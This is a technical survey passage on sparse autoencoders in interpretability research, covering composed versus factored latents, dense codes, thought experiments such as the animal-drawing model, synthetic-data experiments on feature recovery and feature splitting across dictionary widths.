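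In the colour and shape example, a flat boundary can separate either both blue objects or just the blue square from the rest. A ReLU encoder can therefore implement either the factored or the composed dictionary, and the sparsity penalty and the SAE's width determine which one it learns. When the layer represents colour and shape additively, no linear readout can pick out "blue or square but not both", so the SAE would need two latents, one per combination, even if the rest of the network used the property as a single feature.

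Graded variables such as size cause a different problem. If size varies along one straight direction, a ReLU latent can respond to everything above a certain size, but not to medium-sized objects alone. A TopK encoder without separate biases for its latents has trouble with magnitude of any kind. Doubling an activation's distance from the SAE's centre doubles the input to every latent, so the encoder selects the same $k$ latents and only their activations change.

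The fixed $k$ also means that dense variables leave fewer active atoms for sparse features. Suppose a layer carries twenty dense binary variables alongside thousands of sparse features, and $k$ is 32. With one atom per value, the dense variables use 20 active atoms on every token and leave 12 for everything else. Grouped into four blocks of five, they use 4 and leave 28, but require 88 more atoms in the dictionary. The TopK objective can therefore favor conjunctions of a layer's few dense variables even if nearly all of the layer's features are sparse.

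## Thought experiments about models that compute with dense variables

Conjunction latents are misleading only if the network computes with other variables. Nobody knows which variables a real language model computes with, so researchers have debated this through imagined networks whose workings they can specify.

### A model that draws animals

In the comments on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), a LessWrong debate between several researchers, a reader asked whether SAEs hadn't already given clear evidence of superposition. If an SAE has 16 times as many latents as the layer has dimensions, and half the latents are interpretable, the layer seems to hold eight interpretable directions per dimension. A commenter named Lucius answered with a thought experiment.

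One thought experiment concerns a transformer that draws whatever animal the user asks for. Its first thirty layers process the request and pass on fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and length of tail. The next thirty layers use these numbers to work out which shapes to draw. The second half has no category for giraffes, and "giraffe" is just one setting of the fifty numbers. Lucius guessed that if an SAE were trained on the second half, using requests for far more than fifty kinds of animal, its latents would stand for "giraffe", "elephant" and so on, and that a larger SAE would add latents such as "fat giraffe". An analyst who counted these latents might conclude that the layer represents thousands of animal features in a small space, although it carries only fifty variables.

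Lucius reported no experiment, but the geometry makes the guess plausible. Suppose 1,000 animals lie in random directions from the centre of the fifty-dimensional space. The cosine similarity between two of them typically has a magnitude of about 0.14, and the animal closest to the giraffe has a similarity of only about 0.44. A latent that points toward the giraffe and has a threshold above 0.44 therefore fires only for giraffes. Real animals are more clustered, so a small SAE would probably use a single latent for both horses and donkeys.

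It is less certain that a larger SAE will learn a "fat giraffe" atom next. A single giraffe atom reproduces only an average giraffe, and the SAE can reduce the error by adding either a fat version of each animal or one "fat" atom that all animals share. For 1,000 animals, separate versions take 2,000 atoms, with one active at a time. Sharing a "fat" atom takes only 1,001, but fat animals then need two active atoms. Binary variables involve the same tradeoff between width and L0, so the outcome depends on the SAE's settings as well as on the network.

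The two descriptions also lead to different predictions. If an experimenter set the fifty variables to the values for a unicorn, the second half would draw one, even with no unicorns in the training data and a first half that could never produce those values. A catalogue of familiar animals gives no reason to expect this.

Lucius concluded more generally that a sparse dictionary is almost the opposite of what an algorithm that generalises well would use. Good summary variables, such as the temperature and volume of a gas, can occur in any combination, so a few of them cover many situations. Sparse variables, he argued, carry information about one another and can therefore be compressed. This is true of animal species, since a giraffe can't also be an elephant, but sparsity alone doesn't imply it. The features in Elhage and colleagues' toy networks were sparse and independent, and those networks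 still benefited from storing them as separate directions.

### Sparse tasks with dense codes

Another commenter accepted the argument for the drawing model but doubted that it applies to language models. The drawing model does the same thing on every input, and fifty coordinates describe it completely, so its task has no sparsity for an SAE to find. A language model can do a huge number of things but does roughly one of them on any given input.

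Suppose each of these tasks has its own compact, dense code. A single code combining them would have coordinates for the height of the animal in a drawing, the mood of a Latin verb, the position in a piece of Rust code and the politics of an op-ed's author. It would need far more coordinates than the layer has dimensions, and would use most of its capacity for combinations that never occur. The network can instead reuse the same dimensions for different tasks. A task's variables are then all active during that task and inactive otherwise, so they are sparse over the whole dataset. On this view, an SAE should separate the tasks and leave the dense code within each one intact.

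The training objective does not directly reward this. According to the commenter, the sparsity penalty still favours composed latents within each task, but dictionary size is limited and other tasks need atoms too. The SAE could represent animals with 50 latents that fire together or with 1,000 that fire one at a time, and it may not have room for the 1,000. A third commenter gave a smaller example, with activations clustered around five points, $w$, $x$, $y$, $z$ and $y+z$. An SAE with room for only two atoms does best with $y$ and $z$, because together they also cover $y+z$.

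With room for five atoms, though, $y+z$ can have its own, so only one latent is active there instead of two. The protection disappears as the dictionary grows. Suppose a language model has 1,000 tasks like the animal one. Dense codes for all of them take 50,000 atoms, and composed codes take a million. The widest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained, with 131,072 atoms, has room only for the dense codes, but Gao and colleagues' largest SAE, with 16 million latents, could hold the composed codes many times over. These numbers are only illustrative, since no one knows how many tasks a language model has, and if there are a million, even the dense codes won't fit in either dictionary.

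A narrow dictionary may not preserve the dense code either. A TopK SAE with $k = 32$ cannot have fifty latents active at once, however large its dictionary. Limiting the width also doesn't discourage combining binary variables in pairs. If each value has its own atom, two binary variables already use four atoms, and their four joint values need no more than that.

The reply is weakest for variables that every task uses, such as how formal a text is or a token's position in it. These variables are always active, so they aren't sparse even if tasks are. Limited dictionary size does little to stop an SAE from composing them, because the extra atoms are needed only once, not once per task. Composing twenty binary variables in blocks of five takes only 88 extra atoms, a small fraction of the tens of thousands of latents an SAE can have.

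If activations consist of sparse tasks with dense codes inside them, a decomposition can be built with the same structure. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun split activations into subspaces of several dimensions instead of single directions. Their opening example is a tree that changes from a sapling to a redwood and from green leaves to red. An ordinary SAE might use a separate latent for each kind of tree, whereas a single block can represent "tree", with coordinates that vary with size and color. They report that most concepts in the vision models they studied are multidimensional, and that blocks give a more parsimonious description. This supports the idea of dense codes within sparse units, at least for vision. It doesn't resolve the shared variables, because a block for them would be active on every input and so wouldn't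 be sparse.

### Colour, shape and the next layer

In January 2025, *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, extended the worry about animals into a claim about every method that analyses one layer's activations in isolation. The paper distinguishes features of the activations from features of the model. Features of the activations describe the statistical structure of the vectors in a layer, for example by encoding them in as few bits as possible. Features of the model are the variables the model computes with. One way to define the model's features precisely is to find the decomposition that gives the simplest causal graph of the whole network, with the fewest connections between features in different layers.

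The post's main example for dense codes has four objects: a blue square, a blue circle, a red square and a red circle. Later layers read colour and shape separately, but an SAE with four latents will still learn one latent per object, because each object then needs one active latent instead of two. Adjusting the sparsity penalty probably wouldn't help. A researcher could build a method that prefers separate colour and shape latents, but this would assume the answer. In a real layer, nobody would know in advance to look for a two-by-two structure among all the other features.

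A pair of networks shows why one layer's activations cannot settle the matter. Let $c$ be 1 for blue and 0 for red, let $s$ be 1 for a square and 0 for a circle, and let both networks represent an object as $c\,\mathbf{u} + s\,\mathbf{v}$. In network A, one unit of the next layer reads $c$ and another reads $s$. In network B, the next layer has four units:

| Unit in network B | Fires for |
|---|---|
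| ReLU($c+s-1$) | Blue square |
| ReLU($c-s$) | Blue circle |
| ReLU($s-c$) | Red square |
| ReLU($1-c-s$) | Red circle |

The layer under study has the same activations in both networks, so any method that uses only those activations must return the same dictionary for both. A dictionary of colour and shape describes only A correctly, and a dictionary of the four objects describes only B correctly.

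In both networks, the space splits into a colour part and a shape part. One commenter objected that an analyst could notice this split without looking at later layers, but it doesn't distinguish the networks because both have it. Choosing the sparser dictionary doesn't help either. The factored dictionary can have the lower L0 when several properties are active at once, but a network need not compute with the sparser set.

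Network B is plausible. Anthropic's *Distributed Representations* (2023), a note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, discusses a code with one neuron for every pair of shape and colour. This code can represent a red circle and a blue square at the same time without mixing up their properties, which a purely additive layer can't do, so its extra neurons are less wasteful than they look.

Activations can also contain structure that a network never uses. Apollo Research imagines a network that computes some function of two inputs, $x$ and $y$, and treats them as unrelated. If every point in the data happens to lie on a complicated curve, so will the activations, and an SAE may divide the curve into hundreds of segments with a latent for each. The curve belongs to the data. (Comparisons with randomly weighted networks, which commenters on the animal model had already tried, address a version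 of this problem.)

Computation also produces by-products. Suppose ten ReLU neurons approximate $x^2$, with output weights $\mathbf{w}$ that combine their activations $\mathbf{a}$ into $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{a}$. The next layer uses only the direction $\mathbf{w}$ and ignores the nine dimensions perpendicular to it. Neither an SAE nor principal component analysis is likely to return $\mathbf{w}$, because nothing in the activations distinguishes it from other directions. But the gradient of the output with respect to the activations is $\mathbf{w}$ on every input, so an analyst can find $\mathbf{w}$ by computing that gradient.

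### What interventions can add

Several commenters objected that interpretability researchers already look at downstream effects by changing a candidate feature during a forward pass and checking whether the output changes as expected. These interventions can supply the missing information, but they need some care.

Suppose network B computes whether an object is blue by adding its blue-square and blue-circle units. Replacing a red square's activation with a blue square's then has the same effect on the output as in network A, because both networks classify all four objects correctly. But if we set the activation to the average of the four, $c = s = 0.5$, network A computes a blueness of 0.5, while all four units in B are inactive and the sum is 0. As with the unicorn, the test can distinguish the networks because it uses an activation that no object in the data produces.

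Ordinary steering experiments are less informative. Adding a "blue square" atom to a red circle's activation produces a blue square in both networks, so a sensible effect on the output doesn't show that the network uses "blue square" as a unit. A defender of the Apollo post made a similar point, asking how anyone would distinguish a true feature from a direction merely close to one.

Interventions have nonetheless helped identify the units of computation in real models. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* describes models that represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles, and that use these circles for modular arithmetic in some tasks. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave evidence that the circle is the basic unit of computation in these tasks. A dictionary with one latent per weekday could reconstruct the same activations without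 showing that the model computes with the circle.

Such results are compatible with Apollo Research's thesis, which concerns methods that examine a layer alone. But using more layers isn't always enough. Transcoders, which learn to predict a layer's output from its input, and crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for several layers, are also trained to be sparse. If colour and shape stay combined in the same way from layer to layer, sparsity still favours learning four objects.

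### Composed latents as a translation

A composed dictionary may be good enough. One commenter on the Apollo post argued that a network has no concept of "red" or "red square", and that researchers have to translate its computation into human terms anyway. Red squares and red circles together include everything red, so an analyst can recover the influence of redness by combining their influences. The reply was that the same reasoning would justify working with individual neurons, which describe the activations perfectly and can also be combined into any feature. The commenter answered that people can understand "red square" but usually can't understand a neuron.

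That is a real advantage, but it shrinks as the number of combinations grows. In the drawing model, a circuit that reads furriness would appear to be connected to a thousand animals. An analyst could add up the connections, but only after guessing to look for furriness.

*Or, partly against discussion about generic “features” in mechanistic interpretability* (2026), by a researcher who posts as LawrenceC, takes a more favourable view of composed latents and compares them to case analysis. A software tester who can't check every input divides the inputs into classes within which the program should behave alike, then tests each class. Composed latents could play the same role for a network. The paper's example is a model that sorts blue and red eggs and cubes, examined on twenty images. As an SAE grows, its latents might first represent the two properties, colour and shape, then the four kinds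 of object, and finally each individual image. Minor cues such as a furry or translucent surface could encourage the move from properties to objects, because they push the four objects out of the plane that colour and shape define, so those two properties no longer fully describe them.

LawrenceC considers all three descriptions legitimate for some purpose, but concedes that those that depart from the network's real variables will probably generalise differently from the network. This seems right, so the value of a composed dictionary depends on the question. It can help someone test behaviour on familiar kinds of input, provided the network behaves uniformly within each kind, but it is a poor guide to behaviour on combinations absent from the SAE's training data.

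A network might also use both descriptions at once. In a later version of the animal example, a language model represents 1,000 animals in a subspace spanned by fifty attributes. Some circuits read animal directions to look up facts about elephants, while others read attributes, for example to infer that a furry animal may trouble people with allergies. The activation is a weighted sum of animal directions, and it is also a weighted sum of attribute directions:

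$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{1000} c_i\,\mathbf{f}_i = \sum_{j=1}^{50} c'_j\,\mathbf{f}'_j$$

Adding the two sums gives $2x$, so no dictionary can reconstruct $x$ with all 1,050 values as its latent activations. Halving the values fixes the total, but every circuit then appears to depend on both sets. A critic replied that such animals are only bundles of attributes, since the scheme has no separate elephant label to combine freely with "tiny" or "pink". But if circuits use the elephant direction, leaving it out of the dictionary makes those circuits much harder to understand. A network like this has no single correct dictionary for an SAE to find.

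### The strong feature hypothesis

Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, has criticised what he calls the strong feature hypothesis, a broader view that makes a single correct dictionary seem plausible. It holds that all of a network's computation operates on linear directions, and that each direction has one meaning that people can understand in isolation. If both claims were true, a large enough catalogue of directions would describe the network completely, and researchers could make a model safe by checking every entry. Smith thinks there is good evidence for a weaker claim, that networks represent many things as linear directions.

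Smith objects to the catalogue using an example of coloured shapes. With three colours and three shapes, a network may use six variables, while an SAE with enough latents learns a separate latent for each of the nine combinations. Anthropic researchers speculated that there might be orders of magnitude more features than their 34-million-latent SAE had found. Some of these additional features could be real, but others could be combinations of variables already in the catalogue. Smith compares listing such combinations to Borges's story of Funes, a man with perfect memory who gives every number its own name and can't see that this defeats the purpose of a number system.

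The meaning of an entry may also depend on the circuit that uses it. While studying how small Pythia models handle relative clauses, Smith found latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural, but the inputs that activated them most strongly across the whole dataset suggested something more specific. An analyst who labelled the latents from those inputs alone would have missed their role in the circuit. A variable like the counter in a program's loop would be even harder to label this way, because it corresponds to nothing in the input or output.

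Smith's most far-reaching argument, which he takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system can know something without representing it explicitly. For example, the chess program AlphaZero may prefer a move because of a long search through possible continuations. Its final choice must appear somewhere in the system, but the reason for it need not exist as a variable that anyone could read off, and in that case a larger or better dictionary would not help.

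The drawing model is a much easier case because all fifty of its variables are explicit and linear, and people can understand each one. It satisfies the strong feature hypothesis, yet an SAE could still return animals instead of these variables. The problem of dense codes can therefore arise even in a network that fits the hypothesis perfectly, which makes it separate from Smith's arguments about tacit knowledge and unnameable variables. Smith later wrote that he should have rejected the hypothesis with more confidence, though he still considers SAEs useful for exploration.

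## Experiments on synthetic data with known features

In an experiment on synthetic data, the experimenter chooses the features and their directions, generates activations from them, trains an SAE and compares its atoms with the chosen directions. This can show whether trained SAEs behave as the calculations about optimal dictionaries predict, though it can't show which variables a language model uses. It can also show how badly SAEs do when the sparsity assumption is true. Without that baseline, any failure on a real model might look like evidence of a dense code.

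### Two pairs of features in two dimensions

In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) generated data from two sets of two features, which can be pictured as a color (blue or red) and a shape (square or triangle). Every input had exactly one feature from each set, and all four pairs were equally common. A small network compressed the four features into two dimensions. Blue and red never occur together, so the network stored them in opposite directions along one axis, and square and triangle in opposite directions along the other. The SAEs had four latents, enough for the four features or the four pairs but not for both.

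In one version of the data, the two features in an input always had the same strength, a random number between 0 and 1. In all five training runs with the same settings, the SAEs learned mainly diagonal directions, which stand for pairs such as "blue square", and only one run found any original feature. In another version, the two strengths varied independently. Unexpectedly, the SAEs then learned the diagonals more cleanly, at almost every learning rate and L1 coefficient tested.

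A commenter named Lawrence objected that the diagonals were the data's principal directions. When the strengths are equal, every activation lies on one of the two diagonals of a square, and a diagonal atom reproduces it with a smaller total activation. He thought the same was true when the strengths vary independently and the data fill the square. Anders agreed and wrote that the true features of the equal-strength data were not the ones he had intended, so the SAE wasn't really learning composed features there. After another month of work, he also doubted that two sets of mutually exclusive features were the best way to study the problem.

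The objection is mostly right, but principal component analysis would not single out the diagonals in either dataset, because the variance is the same in every direction. The preference for the diagonals comes from the L1 penalty. If reconstruction is exact, the average L1 for each version of the data is as follows.

| Inputs | Atoms for features | Atoms for pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs, equal strengths | 1.00 | 0.71 |
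| Pairs, independent strengths | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 75% single features, 25% pairs with independent strengths | 0.63 | 0.77 |

The equal-strength data therefore show very little, since nothing in them favours the four features over the four pairs. The data with independent strengths are better evidence. ICA would find the original axes in them because the two strengths are independent and uniform, contrary to another commenter's argument that the activations contain no trace of those axes. The SAEs missed the axes, as the L1 calculation for uniform variables predicts.

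This preference for pairs is slight and depends on the penalty. With independent strengths, both dictionaries need two active latents for nearly every input, so an L0 penalty does not favor the diagonals. A TopK SAE with $k = 2$ could reconstruct the data perfectly with either dictionary. With $k = 1$, atoms for pairs would lose 12.5% of the variance and atoms for features would lose 25%, so training would again favor pairs.

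Anders and colleagues also tried data in which 75% of inputs contained one feature alone. Each feature appeared by itself in 18.75% of inputs, and each pair in only 6.25%. More SAEs found the original features, but some still learned pairs, with no clear trend in the learning rate or the L1 coefficient. The L1 penalty can't explain the pairs, because atoms for single features have a lower L1 than atoms for pairs once more than about 22% of inputs contain a single feature. These SAEs had apparently converged to a solution that was worse by their own training objective. Demian Till, whose earlier post had prompted the experiment, noticed something similar in the equal-strength runs, where few SAEs reached the diagonals exactly. He suspected that training gets stuck easily in so few dimensions, and Anders replied that larger dictionaries seemed to do better in preliminary tests.

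The remaining evidence is a small experiment confirming the theory that, for dense variables with evenly spread values, an L1 penalty can lead an SAE to learn combinations of the variables even though the variables can be identified from the data. The experiment is too small to show how common this is. Composing two sets of two features also requires no extra atoms, and the authors expected SAEs to recover the true features when the sets are larger.

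### Dense latents from sparse features

A much larger experiment used sparse features but produced a dense learned code. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) placed 256 features along random directions in 64 dimensions. Each was active on one input in 32, with a strength between 1 and 2, so about eight were active at once. Some features were nested, so a child feature could be active only when its parent was. The design came from a research agenda by Lionel Levine, which asked when an SAE recovers all the features and when it merges nested ones. Merging is the best solution for two nested features and is related to the absorption seen in other toy models.

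Plascencia trained 200 SAEs across ten combinations of nesting, L1 coefficient and dictionary width, and none recovered all 256 features or merged a pair. Recovery required a separate atom for every feature, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. For the median feature, the closest atom had a similarity of between 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the settings. A dictionary of 256 random directions would reach about 0.34. At the best settings, only 3.6% of features had a matching atom.

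The SAEs nonetheless reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, with an error of roughly 0.1% of the average squared length or less. Their codes were 10 to 28 times denser than the true ones. Between about 75 and 123 latents fired on an average input, compared with four to eight active features. (The count includes every activation above $10^{-8}$, so some of these latents contribute next to nothing.)

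A ReLU SAE can reconstruct a 64-dimensional layer exactly without finding any features, if it has two atoms for each dimension, one pointing each way. One atom in each pair is active on any input, so half of the latents fire. Only the sparsity penalty discourages this solution. In the densest of Plascencia's learned codes, 48% of the latents fired, which is close to the half that would fire in this solution.

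A dense learned code therefore does not show that the network's own code is dense. An analyst who knew only the trained SAE might have concluded that the layer carried a hundred variables at once, when it carried at most eight on average. An analyst could also undercount the variables. In the equal-strength data of Anders and colleagues, both variables had a value on every input, but an SAE with atoms for pairs of values needed only one active latent.

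Plascencia doubled the number of updates for the settings with the best median similarity, but it rose only from 0.727 to 0.729. Training on small random batches, as researchers normally do, reached about the same level 64 times faster. The speedup made it practical to cover all 165 combinations in the original design with another 3,300 SAEs, and again none recovered the dictionary or merged a pair. A third of those SAEs had only 128 latents, too few to match all 256 features, so only the other 2,200 tested recovery. The share of matched features peaked at 4.6%, among SAEs with 512 latents.

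These results apply to one fixed set of feature directions and to a basic SAE with a ReLU, an L1 penalty and no method for reviving latents that stop firing. The penalty was also weak, since even at the largest coefficient Plascencia used, 0.01, an isolated feature of typical strength would lose less than 1% of its activation. Similarity was higher at 0.003 than at 0.01, so a stronger penalty might not have helped, but Plascencia didn't test this.

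A smaller experiment suggests that feature recovery depends heavily on the type of SAE and its settings. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a network to represent 32 sparse features in eight dimensions. The network kept 22 features and dropped the ten least important. A TopK SAE with $k = 4$ recovered all 22 in each of three runs, while the best SAE with an L1 penalty recovered 77% on average. Its penalty coefficient was 0.1, enough to shrink a typical isolated feature by about 10%. Recovery fell steeply with a weaker L1 penalty or a larger $k$.

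But Bal's standard of recovery was much easier to meet than Plascencia's. A feature counted as recovered if any of 128 atoms had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it. In eight dimensions, 128 random directions would recover about 11% of features, the same share as the TopK SAE with $k = 13$. A matching atom also may not detect the feature. Even in a well-trained SAE, Bal found that two of the 22 features had matching latents that never fired when the feature was present.

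### A wrong dictionary or a wrong encoder

An SAE might fail because its atoms point in the wrong directions or because its encoder activates the wrong latents. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, separated these explanations by replacing one part at a time. Their features had strengths between 0 and 1, outnumbered the dimensions, and were mostly inactive on any given input. One setting had 100 features in 47 dimensions, with up to ten active at once.

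The FISTA algorithm could replace an SAE's encoder. It uses a fixed dictionary and searches for a sparse code separately for each input. An encoder computes the code in one step, whereas FISTA repeats two operations until the code stops changing. It adjusts the code to reduce the reconstruction error, then shrinks the activations and sets the smallest to zero.

FISTA recovered the feature values almost perfectly when given the true dictionary, with a correlation of at least 0.95 between true and recovered values at every scale tested, from 50 features to 10,000. The activations therefore contained enough information to recover the features. When the researchers gave FISTA a trained SAE's dictionary, it did little better than the SAE's own encoder, and starting the search from the encoder's output didn't help much. The SAE's atoms pointed in substantially wrong directions, and no choice of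 latents could correct for this.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the dictionary is the limiting factor, although they also find faults in the encoder. More data did not fix the SAEs, though it did help a classical method that alternates between FISTA and dictionary updates. With 100 features, this method's correlation with the true values rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 once it had 1,000 training examples. But with 5,000 features, it did about as poorly as the SAEs, and its atoms had an average similarity of only about 0.25 to the true directions. Learning a large dictionary seems to be hard even when the features are sparse.

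A better encoder may not fix strange latents in a dense code. If the dictionary's atoms stand for "blue square" and "red triangle", a more careful search will measure the amounts of blue square and red triangle more accurately, but it can't return blue. Swapping components in the same way would also be informative on dense data, but the experimenter would need to compare the losses as well as the recovered codes. In the sparse experiments, the true features are what a good sparse coder ought to find, whereas with dense variables a dictionary of combinations like "blue square" may achieve a lower loss than the true one.

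### Too few active latents, or too few latents

*Sparse but Wrong* compares trained SAEs with an SAE built from the true features, using synthetic data with sparse features. Its larger experiment has 50 features along perpendicular directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 11 active at once. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the true features, but with L0 set to 5, every latent mixed several features. The SAE trained at an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, whereas the one built from the true features and held to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. Better training would not have fixed this, because the wrong dictionary scored better on the training objective.

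A case with two perpendicular features shows why. Let both have a strength of 1, and allow only one latent to fire. If each atom matches one feature, the SAE loses a whole feature whenever both are present, for a squared error of 1. Now turn the first atom by a small angle $\theta$ toward the second feature. The two relevant errors become

$$\text{both features present: } 1 - \sin 2\theta, \qquad \text{first feature alone: } \sin^2\theta$$

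For a small angle $\theta$, mixing reduces the error by about $2\theta$ when both features are present and increases it by only $\theta^2$ when the first appears alone. Some mixing therefore always lowers the average error if the features sometimes occur together. *Sparse but Wrong* proves this with essentially the same argument.

The proof applies even to independent features, but the trained SAEs mixed features only when the features were correlated. In a smaller experiment, five features were each active 40% of the time, so the correct L0 was 2. The researchers started an SAE at the true solution and lowered L0 to 1.8. When one feature was positively correlated with the other four, the latents for those four picked up some of its direction. When the correlation was negative, they picked up some of the opposite direction, and when there was no correlation, they picked up neither. The difference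 probably arises because the SAE in the proof has no bias, whereas a trained SAE can use its bias to supply the average contribution of the features its active latents leave out. Mixing then reduces the error only if the active features help predict how that contribution differs from its average, which they do when features are correlated.

SAEs can also mix features when the dictionary is too narrow. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained SAEs with a single latent on data with two perpendicular features. When the features were independent, the latent learned the more common one, and the bias absorbed the other at a strength of 0.2, equal to its frequency. When the second feature could appear only with the first, the latent mixed the two, and the second contributed about a quarter as much to the latent's direction as the first.

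We can calculate this ratio. In that experiment, the first feature appeared alone on 20% of inputs and with the second on another 5%. Ignoring the bias, the best single direction is the leading eigenvector of

$$0.20\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + 0.05\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.25&0.05\\0.05&0.05\end{pmatrix}$$

Its second entry is 0.24 times its first, close to what the SAE learned. The latent is a compromise that minimises reconstruction error and doesn't correspond to any variable in the data.

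Chanin and colleagues call this hedging. A strong enough L1 penalty prevented it when the features were weakly and positively correlated, but not when they were negatively correlated or nested. SAEs with a latent for each feature learned correlated features correctly. The researchers also looked for hedging in SAEs trained on Google's language model Gemma 2 2B, by adding 64 latents to each SAE and measuring how far the existing atoms shifted along the new directions. The effect was much larger in narrow SAEs, but persisted at the greatest width they tested, 65,536 latents.

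A latent that responds to several variables is weak evidence of mixed selectivity in the network. The latent may instead result from correlated sparse features and a dictionary with too few latents, or too few active ones. Both conditions are probably common. *Sparse but Wrong* finds that SAEs on two language models identify known concepts best at an L0 of around 200, while many published SAEs have an L0 below 100.

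The same paper proposes finding a good L0 without known features by measuring the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of atoms. Mixing makes atoms more alike, and in the experiments with 50 features the average was lowest at the correct L0. The measure is less useful for detecting composed atoms. If a layer carries fifty binary variables in perpendicular directions, the factored dictionary and the dictionary of composed pairs have exactly the same set of similarities. In the experiment by Anders and colleagues, the diagonals are also as perpendicular as the true axes. Anders and colleagues tried adding a penalty on similar atoms to the loss, and it didn't help.

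SAEs still detect sparse features imperfectly at a more realistic scale. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated activations from 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with correlations, hierarchies and an average of 34 features active per input. They used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, to measure how well each latent detected the feature that its atom matched best. The best SAEs scored about 0.88. Supervised classifiers trained on the same activations averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features.

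The SAEs in this test had only 4,096 latents, so some hedging was unavoidable. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this width because real SAEs also have fewer latents than a language model has features. They also tested an SAE that selects its latents one at a time, basing each choice on the part of the activation not yet reconstructed. It reconstructed the activations best but scored poorly at finding the features. When they packed the features into fewer dimensions, its reconstructions improved while its features got worse, apparently because its more flexible encoder used accidental overlaps between directions.

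They attribute the problem to the SAEs and their training, since every feature in the data is a linear direction. This is a fair reading of the synthetic results, but it doesn't establish whether real activations meet the same assumption. Bad training and a dense code could also both affect an SAE at the same time.

### Which experiments had a dense ground truth

Only one of these experiments tests a dense code in the strict sense. The number of features active at once makes the difference clear.

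| Experiment | Known features | Average number active | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anders and colleagues, pairs only | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Chanin and colleagues, one-latent SAEs | 2 | less than 1 | 50 |
| *Sparse but Wrong*, small | 5 | 2 | 20 |
| *Sparse but Wrong*, large | 50 | 11 | 100 |
| Barin-Pacela and colleagues, one setting | 100 | at most 10 | 47 |
| Bal | 32 | 1.6 | 8 |
| Plascencia | 256 | 4 to 8 | 64 |
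| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 | 34 | 768 |

The four features of Anders and colleagues encode two variables, colour and shape, and in the data with pairs only, both variables have a value on every input. The five-feature data in *Sparse but Wrong* are an intermediate case, with each feature active 40% of the time, and an SAE with the right L0 still recovers all five. This fits Wu and Yu's result that occasional zeros are enough to make a dictionary of perpendicular atoms a local minimum of L1. But the SAE had only five latents, so it could not have learned a separate atom for every combination. The remaining experiments use sparse features, and the work on hedging and on L0 adds correlations between them.

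None of these studies trained SAEs on a larger set of dense variables while varying width and L0. Fifty binary variables along perpendicular directions would be a good start. The calculation for optimal dictionaries predicts that a TopK SAE with $k = 10$ and 320 latents will learn combinations of five variables, but that combinations will have no advantage at $k = 50$. Comparing the trained SAE's loss with the losses of the factored and composed dictionaries would show whether any failure comes from the objective or from training.

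A harder version would add a few dense variables to thousands of sparse features, since a language model may well contain both. All of these experiments also leave out interactions, because their activations are plain sums of feature directions, with no term for a combination such as blue and square together. Compute should not be much of an obstacle, at least for the simpler version, since Plascencia's 3,300 extra SAEs took 29.5 GPU-hours in total.

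## Feature splitting and conjunction latents in larger dictionaries

Nobody has a list of a real language model's features to check an SAE against. But researchers can train SAEs of several widths on the same activations and follow what happens to each latent as the dictionary grows.

### Base64 and the first account of splitting

Bricken and colleagues described feature splitting in 2023. Their dictionary of 512 latents had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The dictionary of 4,096 had three, and the dictionary of 16,384 had many more. Of the three, one responded more strongly to letters and another to digits. The third responded to base64 strings that decode to readable text, which the researchers worked out after noticing its strong response to a token that encodes six spaces in a row.

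Digits also occur outside base64, so "digit in base64" is a conjunction that separate latents for digits and base64 could have described together. The latent for base64 strings that encode readable text looks more like a real subtype, because the distinction between those strings and other base64 strings applies only within base64.

The finer latents also differ in which next tokens they promote. A broad latent for "the" in mathematical prose promotes words like "denominator" and "theorem", while a finer one for machine learning promotes "dataset" and "classifier". This is weaker evidence for separate features than it seems, because in a one-layer model each direction adds its own contribution to the score of every possible next token (apart from a final rescaling). A direction for "the" that promotes nouns and a direction for machine learning that promotes the field's vocabulary would together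 favour "dataset" as well, so only an effect beyond their sum would require a separate feature.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that dictionary learning with unlimited width would return an idealised set of features. Features with similar effects on the output would have similar directions, and a small dictionary would summarise each cluster of them with a single latent. Something would have to limit the splitting, though, because an SAE with unlimited width could also keep one atom for every activation. They also noticed that latents merge as well as split between one width and the next, so the refinement isn't a tree. We would expect merging if latents for "blue" and "square" combine into one for "blue square".

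Dense and sparse codes can both produce splitting in small dictionaries, but they should affect the existing latents differently as the dictionary widens. In the calculation for fifty binary variables, each near-doubling of the width adds a variable to every conjunction, so "blue square" is replaced by "large blue square", which fires on half as many inputs. This can continue for as long as the data contain new combinations. If the layer instead has rare atomic features, a sufficiently wide SAE should keep "blue" and "square" and use the extra width for features it had missed.

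### Stitching dictionaries of different sizes

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) developed SAE stitching, a method for telling these cases apart. They trained eight SAEs, with widths from 768 to 98,304, on a middle layer of GPT-2 Small. An SAE's output is a sum of contributions from its latents, so they could add a latent from a large SAE to a small one and measure how the reconstruction error changed. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the small SAE lacked. If it rises, the small SAE already represented that information and now counts it twice.

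Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so each latent in the larger SAE is compared with the most similar decoder direction in the smaller one. If the cosine similarity is below 0.7, the latent is classed as novel, and otherwise as a reconstruction latent. The threshold is 0.7 because latents below it tend to reduce the error when added, while those above it tend to increase it. For two public SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, the threshold was 0.4.

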